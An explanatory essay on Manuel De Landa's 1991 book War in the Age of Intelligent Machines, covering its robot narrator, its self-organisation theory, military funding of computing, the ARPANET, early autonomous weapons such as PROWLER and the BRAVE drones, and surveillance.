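# Manuel De Landa's War in the Age of Intelligent Machines

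## What is the book, and why does a robot tell it?

*War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* is a history of warfare and computing by Manuel De Landa, a Mexican-born artist, programmer and self-taught philosopher. Zone Books published it in New York in December 1991, ten months after the end of the Gulf War. De Landa argues that armies drove a long transfer of judgement from people to machines, and he tells part of the story from the standpoint of a future robot researching its ancestry. In its description of the book, the publisher presented the guided missiles of the time as part of "a much larger transfer of cognitive structures from humans to machines".

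De Landa came to the subject from outside academia. Born in Mexico City in 1952, he moved to New York in 1975, studied at the School of Visual Arts and made experimental films. *Raw Nerves* (1980) is among the best known. He then turned to computers. Tyler's *Manuel Delanda Annotated Bibliography* lists a 1986 interview about the films and about his software for building 3D cityscapes. That same year he wrote "Policing the Spectrum", an essay on military codes, the Enigma cipher machine, early hacking and the American intelligence agencies, so he was already working on several of the book's subjects five years before it appeared.

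De Landa held no academic post when the book appeared. The critic Erik Davis, reviewing it for the Voice Literary Supplement (1992), described him as an "outsider intellectual" who made his living from computer graphics for advertising. He taught at Columbia from 1995 and later at Pratt, Pennsylvania and Princeton. He also wrote further books on philosophy and science, beginning with *A Thousand Years of Nonlinear History* (1997) and *Intensive Science and Virtual Philosophy* (2002). In 1998 he lectured on singularities and military theory at a US Army school in Fort Leavenworth.

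The book has three long chapters. The first covers war at four levels: weapons, tactics, strategy and logistics, which means getting men, food, fuel and ammunition to where an army needs them. The second covers computer hardware and software, and the third covers surveillance and the interfaces through which people and computers work together. The four levels of war fit inside one another. Soldiers and weapons make up a formation, formations fight battles, and strategy links battles into a war. The philosopher Nick Land, in *Machines and Technocultural Complexity* (1995), quotes De Landa's rule (p. 23) that the output of each level supplies "the units of assembly for the next level up the scale". De Landa can therefore treat a whole army as a "war machine" whose parts include people, weapons, information and supplies.

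### The robot historian

In a passage Land quotes from page 3, De Landa supposes that his robot "would hardly be bothered" that a person built the first engine, whereas a human historian would usually want to know who did. The robot sees people as "industrious insects pollinating an independent species of machine-flowers", a species that happened to lack its own reproductive organs for part of its evolution.

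This reminds Land of Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, the French philosopher and psychoanalyst from whom De Landa takes much of his vocabulary. One of their favourite examples is a wasp and an orchid. The flower resembles a female wasp, and the male tries to mate with it and flies off carrying pollen. Each species plays a part in the other's life, but they remain separate lines of descent. Samuel Butler had already applied the idea to machines in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a character points out that nobody denies red clover has a reproductive system merely because it needs a bee.

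*De Landa Destratified* (1992), an interview with Davis in Mondo 2000, helps explain why De Landa uses a robot narrator. In it, he imagines an observer who lives on the time-scale of mountains and would see the Himalayas as a ripple and species as flowing matter, but would not notice individual people at all. The robot historian similarly changes what stands out in the history of technology. While a human reader sees the story of the rifle as one about gunsmiths and battles, the robot sees it as one episode in the movement of aim from the marksman's eye and hand into the barrel, then into the gun's calculating equipment, and finally into the missile. The main benefit of the robot narrator is that it reveals this movement, which is hard to see in a history arranged by inventors or wars.

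Using a robot narrator also obscures a good deal. People design and fund machines, which bees don't do for clover. A flower carries the plan for the next flower in its seeds, whereas the plan for a motor lies outside it, in drawings, factories, training courses and the habits of engineers. A careful robot would therefore have to count ministries, contractors and taxpayers as part of its reproductive system, which would bring back the human decisions it had set aside. It would also have no particular reason to ask who gave an order or who died as a result.

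The robot shares the narration with De Landa himself. Gareth Branwyn, reviewing the book for *Wired* in 1993, called the robot "a second narrator of sorts", in a passage that Elon University has collected. De Landa also gives his own opinions. In *1000 Years of War*, a 2003 interview with the journal CTHEORY, he recalled that throughout the book he had criticised the military's tendency to get humans "out of the loop", meaning to let machines make decisions in their place. A reviewer wrote in Dreamflesh's *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* that his remedies, such as better interfaces between people and computers, arrive only in the final pages. Both accounts can be right, since De Landa is already attacking centralised command by page 79, well before he offers remedies.

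### From a moving liquid to the machinic phylum

De Landa looks to physics, rather than to inventors, to explain where machines come from. His example on page 15 is a liquid. While it moves slowly, he writes, its molecules wander and collide at random. Past a certain speed, they begin to move in concert and form intricate patterns of eddies inside larger eddies. This is self-organisation, meaning order that arises from the interactions of the parts without a plan. De Landa uses the word "singularity" for the threshold at which this order appears, which is unrelated to forecasts of runaway machine intelligence.

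Engineers can say roughly where this threshold lies. They use the Reynolds number,

Re = vL/ν,

where v is the speed of the flow, L the width of the channel and ν the fluid's viscosity relative to its density. In an ordinary pipe, smooth flow tends to break up somewhere above a value of about 2,000. (De Landa's description is a generous one, since textbooks usually call the slow, smooth flow the orderly one. He has in mind the great number of molecules that an eddy carries round together.) The formula matters because anyone can measure the three quantities beforehand and predict when the behaviour will change.

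A stranger case is the chemical clock, a mixture that swings back and forth between two states at regular intervals, often with a visible change of colour, though nothing outside it keeps time. De Landa told Mondo 2000 that the first chemist to see this, in the 1950s, could not publish it because it seemed so odd that orderly behaviour should arise spontaneously from matter. Mathematicians call the pattern such a system settles into an attractor. If the system is disturbed slightly, it returns to that pattern. The chemical clock's attractor is a cycle, whereas the pendulum of an unwound clock has a simpler one, hanging still. At a singularity, the attractors change and the system begins to behave differently.

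Very different things can share an attractor. De Landa pointed out in the CTHEORY interview that a soap bubble is round and a grain of salt is a cube, but the particles of each have settled into the arrangement of least energy. An abstract machine is a pattern of this kind considered apart from the material that carries it out. In his military example, an army draws work from a reservoir of loyal citizens as a steam engine draws work from a reservoir of heat. De Landa thinks another abstract machine is common to all four levels of war. A whirlpool keeps its shape by passing energy and disorder through itself. An army similarly holds together as "an island of order in the midst of turmoil" (p. 61) when it spreads confusion among small units that can deal with it locally, instead of letting it pile up at headquarters.

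The machinic phylum is the broadest and least tidy of these ideas. In zoology, a phylum is one of the main branches of the animal kingdom. Deleuze and Guattari, in passages quoted in an online glossary entry, *machinic phylum*, use the term for a technological lineage. Their examples include the sabre and the sword, whose makers followed the variations in a metal and used them to produce hardness, sharpness and finish. A few pages later they broaden the term to "matter in movement, in flux, in variation". De Landa broadens it further, to "the overall set of self-organizing processes in the universe", as quoted in Davis's Voice Literary Supplement review.

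So the term covers both natural processes and lineages of technology, and the artisan connects the two. De Landa's later essay *The Machinic Phylum* (1997) explains this through the blacksmith. Heating, quenching and hammering bring the metal to points at which its structure changes, and the smith learns by experience to use these changes rather than impose a shape on inert material. The book makes the same point with a bullet, which flies stably once it spins fast enough. Physics sets the threshold, but a gunsmith has to discover how to reach it, and later gunsmiths build on the discovery.

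This is a good account of craft. It is weaker as an account of everything, because a category that includes cyclones, enzymes and howitzers cannot by itself explain why howitzers exist. De Landa explains things when he names a particular threshold and shows who used it.

### What he took from Foucault, and what he changed in Deleuze and Guattari

De Landa relies for the human side of the story on Michel Foucault, the French historian and philosopher who described in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) how armies, schools and prisons trained people through drill, timetables and constant observation. Davis remarked that De Landa reads Foucault as "the master of management and organization". Discipline in this sense is a technique for removing judgement. A drill sergeant breaks the loading of a musket into fixed motions, and the recruit repeats them until there is nothing left to decide. Once a task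 has been reduced to a list of steps, a machine may be able to do it. De Landa can therefore connect military drill to computer programs without relying on eddies or chemical clocks.

De Landa takes the term "war machine" from Deleuze and Guattari but uses it differently. Their *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) has a chapter on it, "Treatise on Nomadology", where one heading refers to the "exteriority of the war machine", meaning that it lies outside the state. They argue that nomads invented the war machine and that states acquire one only by taking it over. Goodman's *Turbulence* (1999), a philosophy thesis from Warwick, keeps to this opposition and sets the nomad war machine against the state's "apparatus of capture". De Landa also contrasts nomad cavalry with the infantry of settled empires, but he calls any army a war machine, including the Pentagon's.

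The change lets him compare armies from different centuries using a single vocabulary, but it loses the political point of the original term, which named something that no state could wholly own. When he writes of "the futility of any attempt to dismantle the war machine", he uses "war machine" in nearly the same sense as a peace campaigner would.

### What the machines do

De Landa makes three separate claims in the book that can easily give readers the impression that machines have purposes of their own. These claims need quite different support.

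The robot historian is a way of telling history, so it doesn't need to be proved. It is useful if it reveals connections that other historians miss. On page 3, De Landa is suitably careful to describe only how a robot *would* see us. He was less careful in conversation with Mondo 2000, where he said "We might just be insects pollinating machines" and wondered whether consciousness might pass into silicon through human beings. That is a conjecture about the world, and telling history from a robot's point of view provides no evidence for it.

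Self-organisation in matter, on the other hand, is a scientific finding and involves no intention, as when molecules form an eddy. De Landa occasionally uses verbs that suggest intention. He writes, for example, that metals allowed the early Earth to "explore" possible chemical reactions, but he puts the word in quotation marks and adds that the groping is blind.

De Landa uses the term "predatory machine" for a weapon that finds, selects and attacks people or targets by itself. Whether a given weapon does this depends on whether its design and the rules for its use leave the final choice to attack to a person or a program. We can answer that question, and argue about whether such weapons are a good thing, without a theory of matter. For example, the review *War and Machines* disagrees with De Landa out of hope that robots would fight in place of soldiers, and this objection doesn't depend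 on any view of turbulence.

The machinic phylum should add an explanation of how such weapons could come about without anyone quite intending it. De Landa himself also uses a simpler explanation, which is that armies compete. If each army copies what wins and drops what loses, weapons will develop in directions that no general chose, just as species do. This kind of selection requires variety and rivalry, but armies don't have to resemble liquids for it to work.

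### Whether an army is like a liquid

De Landa knew that this was the doubtful step. In the introduction he warns that his use of self-organisation is "more analogical than mathematical". When an interviewer asked him in 2003 what he had meant, he replied that nobody has the right to propose an attractor without some mathematical evidence that it exists. He did not think a complete model was necessary. One could look for signs of an attractor in a long series of figures, such as prices or voting patterns, and then push the real system, perhaps by spending some money, to see whether it returns to its earlier state. He called this "the only way one can use these ideas non-metaphorically", but he had done none of it for warfare.

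By De Landa's own later standard, the physics in the military history is metaphor, but the book does not always read that way. On page 124 he writes that, as far as the machinic phylum is concerned, "we are simply a very complex dynamical system", and that people can reach critical points like any other physical ensemble. A reader who had forgotten the warning in the introduction would take this as a plain statement of fact, and perhaps De Landa partly meant it as one.

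De Landa's defence is that attractors and thresholds appear in models of many unrelated systems, whatever those systems are made of. He takes this "mechanism-independence" as a promising sign that they will be useful in social science too. That is a reason to investigate whether they apply to armies, but it doesn't show that they do. In the cases where the pattern is known to carry over, someone has written down the equations or made the measurements. For flow in a pipe, for example, engineers use the Reynolds number to predict when turbulence will begin. For an army, there is no agreed list of quantities to measure, let alone a known value at which a crowd of recruits becomes a regiment.

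Without measurements, writers can also use the same image for opposite purposes. Goodman associates smooth flow with the state, and turbulence with the nomads, rioters and guerrillas who escape it. De Landa uses turbulence for the disorder of migrations and invasions (p. 14), but also for the emergence of order, and the disciplined army is one of his main examples of that emergence. Nothing about how liquids move shows which writer is right about armies.

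De Landa kept working on the problem. In a 1997 essay, which Tyler summarises, he explains how one abstract machine could apply literally, rather than by analogy, to rocks, living things and societies. The title of his paper from around 2000, "Can Theories of Self-Organization Help Us Understand Human History?", suggests that he still considered the question open.

Much of the history doesn't depend on the answer. On page 79, for instance, De Landa says of the Vietnam War that the harder commanders tried to achieve certainty from the centre, the more information they had to move and the less certain the result became. Whether that is true doesn't depend on how liquids behave, and historians can check it against message traffic and headquarters records.

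## How did armies shape computers, according to De Landa?

De Landa argues that armies shaped computers mainly through their methods of command. A commander who does not trust subordinates to make decisions has to collect information, process it in one place and send out orders, and computers are good at all of this. De Landa therefore starts long before computers, with three kinds of army that he names after machines: clockwork, motor and network. They differ in how far commanders could trust soldiers to act on their own and how much information had to move during a battle.

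### Three armies

The model clockwork army was that of Frederick the Great of Prussia in the mid-18th century. It relied on mercenaries, displaced peasants, vagrants and convicts, who had little reason to die for Prussia and might well desert if their officers let them out of sight. Drill partly solved this problem, because men who repeat the same movements together for months begin to keep time with one another and feel they belong together. De Landa compares this to separate oscillators falling into a common rhythm.

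Drill also made their fire much faster. According to Religion Dispatches' *Does War Make Sense?*, Frederick's musketeers could keep up volleys in three ranks, where armies 150 years earlier had needed ten. But once the soldiers in the line had their orders, they could do little except carry them out. Since they couldn't respond to anything new, the army had to pass along very little information.

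De Landa traces this kind of drill to the Dutch commander Maurice of Nassau. (De Landa's *Economics, Computers and the War Machine* (1998) puts this in the 1560s, but Maurice was an infant at the end of that decade and his reforms belong to the 1590s.)

De Landa describes the army that came out of the French Revolution as a motor, with loyal citizens as its reservoir. A proclamation of 1793 filled that reservoir by declaring all Frenchmen "permanently requisitioned" for the armies. Because a general can send loyal soldiers out of sight, Napoleon could spread his army across the countryside to search for the enemy, then bring it together for a decisive battle. This required far more information than Frederick's line did, so Napoleon needed scouts, written orders and a staff to pass reports up to him.

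Napoleon's army was a motor only in how it was organised. Military Strategy Magazine's *'So you think you're changed, do you?'* points out that soldiers of three centuries earlier would have recognised most of the weapons in Napoleon's wars. The French engineer Sadi Carnot did not publish his abstract account of the steam engine until 1824, three years after Napoleon died. De Landa sees the likeness in retrospect and no general was copying Carnot's diagram.

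De Landa's first network army is the German army of the Blitzkrieg, the fast campaigns at the start of the Second World War. Radio linked tanks, aircraft, infantry and mobile artillery, so a tank commander could report an obstacle, call for an air attack and change direction within minutes. De Landa insists that this also depended on German commanders telling junior officers what to achieve and trusting them to work out how.

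That trust has to extend to repairs. In 2003 an interviewer suggested to De Landa that the German combination failed when vehicles broke down and their crews could not fix them, whereas many American soldiers could. He agreed that an army becomes "more brittle" when only central planners understand its equipment.

### The bullet that broke up the line

The conoidal bullet, which came between Napoleon and the radio, is De Landa's best example of a weapon that took control away from commanders. Infantry with smoothbore muskets could seldom hit a man much beyond a hundred yards, so they stood close together and fired in volleys. Rifles, which had grooved barrels to spin the bullet, were more accurate but slow to load, because the soldier had to force a tight ball down the barrel. In 1849 the French officer Claude-Étienne Minié introduced a pointed bullet with a hollow base. It slid in easily,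 and the explosion pushed the base outwards into the grooves. An ordinary infantryman could now hit targets several hundred yards away.

The rifle made a dense line of men an excellent target. Soldiers had to spread out and take cover, and one officer could no longer see or shout to them all, so a nearby sergeant or lieutenant had to decide when to move. De Landa said in 2003 that the rifle also upset the ranking of the army's branches, since infantry could now defeat artillery and drive the gunners behind cover.

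Data on past battles broadly support him. An analysis from the Dupuy Institute tentatively concludes that the spacing of troops stayed fairly constant from 1600 to 1815, for reasons other than firepower, and that units have spread out since then as weapons became more lethal. But shells and machine guns contributed to that change too. Generals were slow to accept it, and a great many men died because they were still sent forward in close formations in the American Civil War and in 1914. If Minié's bullet forced commanders to give up control, it did so slowly, since the German storm troops of 1918, small squads that found their own way through the trenches, came almost seventy years later.

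### Why more information can mean less certainty

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, called everything that upsets plans in war "friction", including fear, weather, bad luck and enemy action. De Landa thinks commanders make friction worse when they respond to it by asking for more reports and making more of the decisions at headquarters. He writes that Vietnam "proved the self-defeating nature of centralization" (p. 79, quoted by Land).

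An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 platoons all need to move at once, and one officer at headquarters must approve each move. The officer takes a minute over each request. Conditions on the ground change after half an hour, so any approval given after that is out of date. The table compares this with three other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Messages | Longest wait | Approvals out of date |
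|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters approves each move | 200 | 100 minutes | 70 |
| Headquarters first asks each platoon a question, taking two minutes over each request | 400 | 200 minutes | 85 |
| Platoons act under a general order, and ten ask for help | 120 | 10 minutes | 0 |
| As above, and each platoon also informs two neighbours | 320 | 10 minutes | 0 |

The officer asks the extra question to be more certain, but as a result 85 platoons instead of 70 receive an out-of-date answer. The last arrangement uses more messages than the first but works much faster, because the messages don't all have to queue at one desk.

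This also shows a weakness in De Landa's argument. Ten officers working side by side would cut the longest wait in the first arrangement to ten minutes, and a computer might cut it to seconds. But faster handling would not correct a false report, and it might well encourage headquarters to ask for more reports.

There is good evidence of the overload in Vietnam. Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985), a history that De Landa draws on, describes company commanders fighting on the ground while the battalion, brigade and division commanders watched from separate helicopters, each higher than the last, and could intervene by radio. This evidence supports De Landa on how centralised command worked, but it can't show that centralisation lost the war. The United States would have had the same enemy and the same weak ally in Saigon under any command system.

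De Landa makes a similar argument about supply. General Patton advanced further across France in 1944 than Allied planners had calculated was possible, which De Landa attributes to officers improvising. But while local initiative can find a better route for a convoy, it can't make up for a lack of fuel, and Patton's tanks ran short at the end of August.

De Landa would keep central command because an army still needs a common plan, but he looks for a balance between that plan and the freedom to carry it out. In 2003 he compared centralisation to phosphorus, which feeds the soil in small amounts but poisons it in large ones, and said that only experiment could show how much was too much. He connects armies to computers through factories and offices, which have copied military command. Land also quotes his remark on page 82 that the criticism "reaches beyond the military" for this reason.

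### From gunnery to electronics

Gunnery required armies to do a huge amount of arithmetic. A gunner aiming at something miles away has to allow for distance, wind, air density and the size of the charge. Armies replaced some of this skill with printed firing tables. The people who calculated the tables, many of them women with adding machines, had the job title "computer". Air resistance changes as a shell slows down, so they had to calculate each path in many small steps, and a single table could require thousands of paths.

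Vannevar Bush, an engineer at MIT, built the differential analyser, a machine that did this kind of mathematics with turning wheels and shafts. Kenneth Flamm's *Military Roots* (1988), a chapter in his history of the computer industry, explains that the US War Department funded much of the work and that the Army used one of the machines to calculate firing tables at its proving ground in Maryland. Engineers also realised that they could link the mechanism to a gunsight and use it to control a weapon's fire. Machines were by then taking over judgements that gunners had once made themselves and later made with tables.

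Armies also shaped computers through codebreaking. When US Navy officers brought Bush their plans for punched-card machinery, he decided it was too slow and that they needed special machines many times faster. A small group at MIT developed one, and by the end of the war the Navy had at least seven copies for its work on Japanese codes. The Army paid for ENIAC, America's first electronic digital computer, to speed up the calculation of its firing tables. ENIAC began work in late 1945, too late for the war. Its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

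Flamm also traces the computer to civilian sources, including commercial calculating machines and the British mathematician Alan Turing's work on logic. De Landa accepts this, and concedes in his 1998 essay that the computer would have developed without the war, "perhaps at a slower pace". His case is stronger on what armies wanted from computers once they existed.

One thing armies wanted was smaller computers, because miniature electronics would fit in field radios and missiles. De Landa writes that the Army Signal Corps paid for half of transistor development in 1953. The National Research Council gives a lower figure for the 1950s, when it says the Defense Department funded about 25 percent of transistor research at Bell Laboratories, where the transistor was invented. Both figures could be right if 1953 was an unusually expensive year. De Landa adds that the military lost control of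 transistors and chips once there was a commercial market for them.

### Wars on paper

During the Second World War, scientists began to study military problems such as convoys and bombing with mathematics, a field that came to be called operations research. One of its foundations was a pair of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

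Here A and B are the numbers of soldiers on the two sides, and α and β are the rates at which a soldier on each side puts enemies out of action. Each army shrinks at a rate that depends on the size of the other, so αA² − βB² stays constant during the battle. This means that an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 1,000 soldiers fight two groups of 500 equally good soldiers in turn, they win with about 707 left. If the two groups join up first, the battle is even.

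The equations provide a neat argument for concentrating one's forces, but they don't account for panic, rain or lost orders. De Landa thinks operations research worked well on limited problems of tactics and supply, but badly on strategy, where friction matters most.

His main example of the failure is RAND, a research organisation that the Air Force and Douglas Aircraft set up in 1946. RAND's analysts used the Prisoner's Dilemma to think about the Cold War. In this game, two countries each choose whether to arm. Arming is the safer choice whatever the other country does, so both arm, although both would have preferred to disarm together. But if the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can benefit them, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod showed with computer tournaments around 1980. Analysts who assume a single round therefore largely build conflict into their analysis.

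RAND's social scientists also ran games in which people played the governments. De Landa reports that the players kept refusing to start a nuclear war, and that later games replaced them with two programs named Sam and Ivan. Automating a war game is useful because analysts can run it hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. But the refusals were among the games' most interesting results, and a program will refuse only if someone has written it to allow refusal.

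### The machinist and the tape

De Landa's clearest example of military command inside a factory is numerical control (pp. 153–154), in which coded instructions guide a machine tool. Mass production had already removed most of the skill from making thousands of identical parts, but small batches of complicated parts still depended on machinists, who decided how to make each cut. In the 1950s, according to De Landa's 1998 essay, the Air Force paid for the research, the software, the contractors' machines and the training of programmers and operators. With numerical control, an engineer drew the part, a programmer converted the drawing into instructions, and the machine did the cutting. De Landa quotes the historian David Noble, who called this "a shortening of the chain of command".

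Noble's best evidence that engineers had a choice is a rival method called record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. This automated the work but left the machinist in charge of how to do it. Manufacturers mostly did not adopt it. But the Air Force had a technical reason to prefer numerical control, because some curved aircraft parts are easier to describe with mathematics than to cut by hand even once.

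One objection is that employers want cheaper and more obedient workers whether or not an army is involved. De Landa, following the historian Fernand Braudel, replies that there has never been a single capitalist system of which armies are just one part. His example is the Arsenal in Venice, the largest industrial complex in 15th-century Europe. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks capitalism explains everything, but it doesn't settle the case of numerical control, where the Air Force and the managers wanted much the same thing and it is hard to say who had more influence.

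### How much of the money was military?

The National Research Council estimates that the government provided roughly three-quarters of the computer field's funding before 1960. Defence was the main reason for this spending. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s, and still paid for about 35 percent in 1963.

The largest project was SAGE, an air-defence system in which computers combined radar reports and helped operators direct fighters towards Soviet bombers. Douglas Noble reports in *IBM Research Center* that 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on SAGE at its peak. Volmar (2018) recounts in *The Computer in the Garbage Can* that the Air Force then started almost two dozen more command systems in the late 1950s, most of them descended from SAGE. De Landa would predict this of commanders who hoped to run a war from the centre.

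Private money might have funded the development of computers later, but it was not available at the time. Flamm describes how military officials tried and failed to persuade established companies and investment bankers that computers would be profitable. The military also kept funding computing after a market had developed. The Defense Department provided some 60 percent of federal funding for computer science research between 1976 and 1995, according to figures from the National Academies Press.

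Civilian parts of the government also bought computers and office machines. Haigh (2009), in *Computing the American Way*, notes that the first standard commercial computer in America, a Univac, went to the Census Bureau in 1951. IBM had already grown rich on civilian paperwork. By 1937 it had supplied the new social security offices with more than 400 tabulating machines, and its revenues more than doubled between 1935 and 1940. Haigh writes that historians agree that the office-machine industry was by far the most important ancestor of the computer industry. Companies such as IBM, Burroughs and National Cash Register already had customers with payrolls to process.

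Haigh mentions in a footnote that these companies did not adopt scientific management, Frederick Taylor's method of breaking factory work into timed movements. Several tried to win over their workers with pensions, sports clubs and company songs. This is a problem for De Landa, who traces the computer back through Taylor to Maurice's drill. He could reply that the machines imposed routine on the customers' clerks, however the factories that made them were run.

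De Landa sometimes gives the military too little credit. In a 1998 essay, he says Silicon Valley grew with very little government or military money. But missile and space programmes bought nearly all of the earliest integrated circuits, and Fairchild, a Silicon Valley company, was an important supplier. Mowery finds in *Federal Policy and Semiconductors, Hardware, and Software* that defence now accounts for a much smaller share of demand for chips, computers and software.

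### ARPANET

The book's main counter-example is the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency opened it in 1969. It had no central exchange whose failure would stop the whole network. Its machines cut messages into packets and labelled each packet with its destination, and every machine along the way used the traffic information it had to select the packet's next step. Packets could therefore go round a broken line without anyone at headquarters noticing the break. De Landa sees the same lesson here as in the platoons, and on page 120 he compares the dispersal of control in networks with the way the military was "forced by the conoidal bullet to disperse control in the battlefield".

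The word "forced" fits one of the ARPANET's predecessors better than the ARPANET itself. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed a system of this kind so that communications could survive a nuclear attack, but the military did not build it. The ARPANET began instead because Robert Taylor, who ran the agency's computing office in 1966, wanted researchers to be able to share expensive machines. He had three terminals for three distant computers that could not exchange data. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had already promoted the idea from the same office, and Nemenyi (2019) credits the invention to Licklider's circle.

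The goal of surviving a nuclear attack still had some relevance to the ARPANET. Its designers knew of Baran's work, and Stephen Lukasik, who directed ARPA in the early 1970s, later wrote that the agency's leaders had valued the network for commanding nuclear forces. Taylor more likely started the project to share computers, but its use for military command helps explain why the Pentagon kept paying for it.

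The Pentagon kept more control over the ARPANET than De Landa implies. Its research agency, ARPA, decided who could connect. ARPA's contractor, Bolt Beranek and Newman, monitored the network from a control centre in Massachusetts and could remotely load new software into the machines that routed the packets.

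## What did he foresee about weapons that choose their own targets?

The agency that built the ARPANET, by then called DARPA, also funded the research that worried De Landa most. He expected armies to hand decisions over to computers gradually. Computers would start in an advisory role, making recommendations while people decided, and end up in an executive role, deciding and acting themselves, including on whom to kill.

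De Landa was thinking of expert systems, which store specialists' knowledge as a long list of rules. A rule might link a radar signal of a certain frequency to the type of missile battery that probably sent it. The program's inference engine applies these rules to new cases. De Landa thought that an organisation with its experts' knowledge in one "knowledge bank" would be tempted to do without the experts. In a passage that Gareth Branwyn quotes on his website, De Landa warns that these programs could one day stop being "mere mechanical advisers" and gain "executive capabilities".

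De Landa wrote that weapons "could" choose their own targets, but he gave no date and accepted that such machines needed "radical new breakthroughs" in artificial intelligence and might be "far in the future". He was more certain about what the Pentagon wanted. In his April 1993 review of the book for Technology Review, Will Warner quotes De Landa's claim that the military already had "the will to endow machines with predatory capabilities".

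A program could move from adviser to executive without anyone ordering it. If the program is nearly always right, the officer using it will probably check its advice less carefully, and if the enemy is about to fire, there may be no time to check at all. The officer would still press the button but would decide very little.

A machine can recommend a target, select one, or attack one. It recommends a target if a person still has to make the choice, and selects a target if its choice stands without anyone's approval. It attacks a target when it carries out the strike, as a guided missile does after a person has selected the target. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a certain area. The commander can switch the gun off, but while it is on, it both selects and attacks targets.

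### PROWLER, BRAVE 3000 and Strategic Computing

PROWLER, short for Programmable Robot Observer With Logical Enemy Response, was an armed robot sentry that looked like a miniature tank. Rogers (1984), in *Birth of the Killer Robots*, reported that the prototype carried two machine guns and a grenade launcher, and that buyers would be able to choose whether it needed human permission to fire. A spokesman for the maker, Robot Defense Systems of Colorado, said that in the United States a person would always have to approve the shot, but that other countries had different political and moral views.

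PROWLER itself could do much less. According to *UGV History 101* (Gage, 1995), it could follow a programmed route and avoid some obstacles while sending video to an operator, who could override it. In an Army test in October 1984, it followed a fence by itself, although the testers had slightly modified the fence. In 1985 it fired missiles and a machine gun by remote control, so a person still selected the targets. That year the company had sales of about $3 million but no profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Markets Too Limited*. It went out of business in 1986, five years before De Landa's book described human beings as PROWLER's "prey".

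The BRAVE 3000 was a Boeing drone that flew into enemy airspace, provoked a radar into switching on, and homed in on the signal. De Landa wrote that it was "in a sense 'deciding'" which radar station to destroy. The fate of the BRAVE 200, another Boeing drone with the same purpose, is better documented. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing YCGM-121B Seek Spinner*, it flew to a programmed area, circled until it detected a radar, then followed the beam to its source and exploded. It had a 40-pound warhead and a modified snowmobile engine. The Air Force cancelled it after a last test flight in late 1989 because of its cost and because there were alternatives. Boeing also offered it for sale, but *Boeing CQM/CGM-121 Pave Tiger/Seek Spinner* concludes that apparently no military customer bought it.

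A drone of this kind doesn't need to be very sophisticated to select targets, because a working radar's signal reveals its position. The drone only has to recognise the signal and fly towards it. It can't detect whether the radar stands next to a hospital, and people might not be able to call it back. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On the Horizon* (1988) quotes an Air Force general who said of preprogrammed drones that "you have no control over them except to shoot them down".

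PROWLER and the BRAVE drones both came close to the weapon De Landa feared, one "designed to hunt human beings and destroy them". PROWLER's makers meant it to find human beings, but people aimed and fired its guns. The BRAVE drones selected their own targets, which were radars rather than people.

De Landa's evidence for the Pentagon's intentions was Strategic Computing, a DARPA programme that began in 1983. It included systems to advise fighter pilots, systems to advise commanders managing battles on land and at sea, and a vehicle that drove itself. The Autonomous Land Vehicle carried no weapons and used a video camera and a laser scanner to find the edges of a road. Gage reports that in 1985 it drove at 3 km/h along one kilometre of straight road, and that by 1987 it averaged 14.5 km/h on a harder course and could avoid obstacles.

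In early 1988 DARPA shifted the vehicle project from military demonstrations to scientific experiments. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in *Strategic Computing* (2002), put the cost of the whole programme at about $1 billion by the time it ended in 1993. DARPA had not produced the thinking machines it had hoped for. One of the more successful military AI programs of the period was DART, which advised planners on scheduling transport for the Gulf War.

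Politics also slowed the arming of robots. Gage writes that Congress prohibited weapons on robots in December 1987. But Singer (2009), drawing on the robotics scientist Robert Finkelstein, writes in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* that Congress merely thought a small all-terrain vehicle was a poor weapon against Soviet tanks, and the military mistook this for an objection to all armed robots. In both accounts the Pentagon stopped arming ground robots, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had been determined to build predators.

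### The Panspectron

De Landa thought computers were also taking over the choice of targets in surveillance. He started from the Panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late 18th century. A guard in a central tower could look into any cell but had to choose which one, and the prisoners could never tell whether he was watching them.

De Landa's "Panspectron" removes that choice. He used the word for the system he believed America's National Security Agency (NSA) was building from antenna farms, satellites and cable taps. It collects radio, radar and telephone signals from everyone at once, and computers then search them for words on a watch-list. He writes that "a multiplicity of sensors is deployed around all bodies" (p. 206).

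An example shows why the sorting is difficult. Suppose computers scan the messages of a million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack. The program flags 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else, producing 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. Analysts who spent ten minutes on each alert would need nearly 1,700 hours, so they would be under strong pressure to work faster or let the program rank the alerts. They also wouldn't see the messages the program discards, so nobody would review those decisions.

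In 2003 De Landa said that surveillance had not changed dramatically since the book, apart from an increase in computing power. That increase made it practical to collect data first and look for suspects later, as the book had described. In 2013, more than twenty years after the book came out, documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk and searching them afterwards.

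### Keeping people in the loop

De Landa did not want to stop research on intelligent machines. He argued that the techniques that could remove people from decisions could also produce an interface that would "make the dream of a people-computer partnership a reality". An advisory system built this way might show an officer which reports led to its recommendation and how reliable they were, so that the officer could disagree with it.

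He thought the time to do this was limited. Armies usually take a while to work out how to use a new technology, and until they do, he wrote, "experimentalists outside the war machine" have a chance to take it in another direction. Personal computers were his main hope, because their users could experiment without a central authority.

He rejected sabotage for the same reason. People should use the new technology, he wrote, "instead of choking it with viruses and other forms of terrorist electronic activities". The Dreamflesh reviewer notes that the book mentions a program that a hacker released onto the internet in late 1988. This was the Morris worm, which slowed or stopped thousands of computers. It would have been a poor way to weaken the military, because the Pentagon protected its own network by temporarily disconnecting it from the research network, while universities had to clean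 up their machines.

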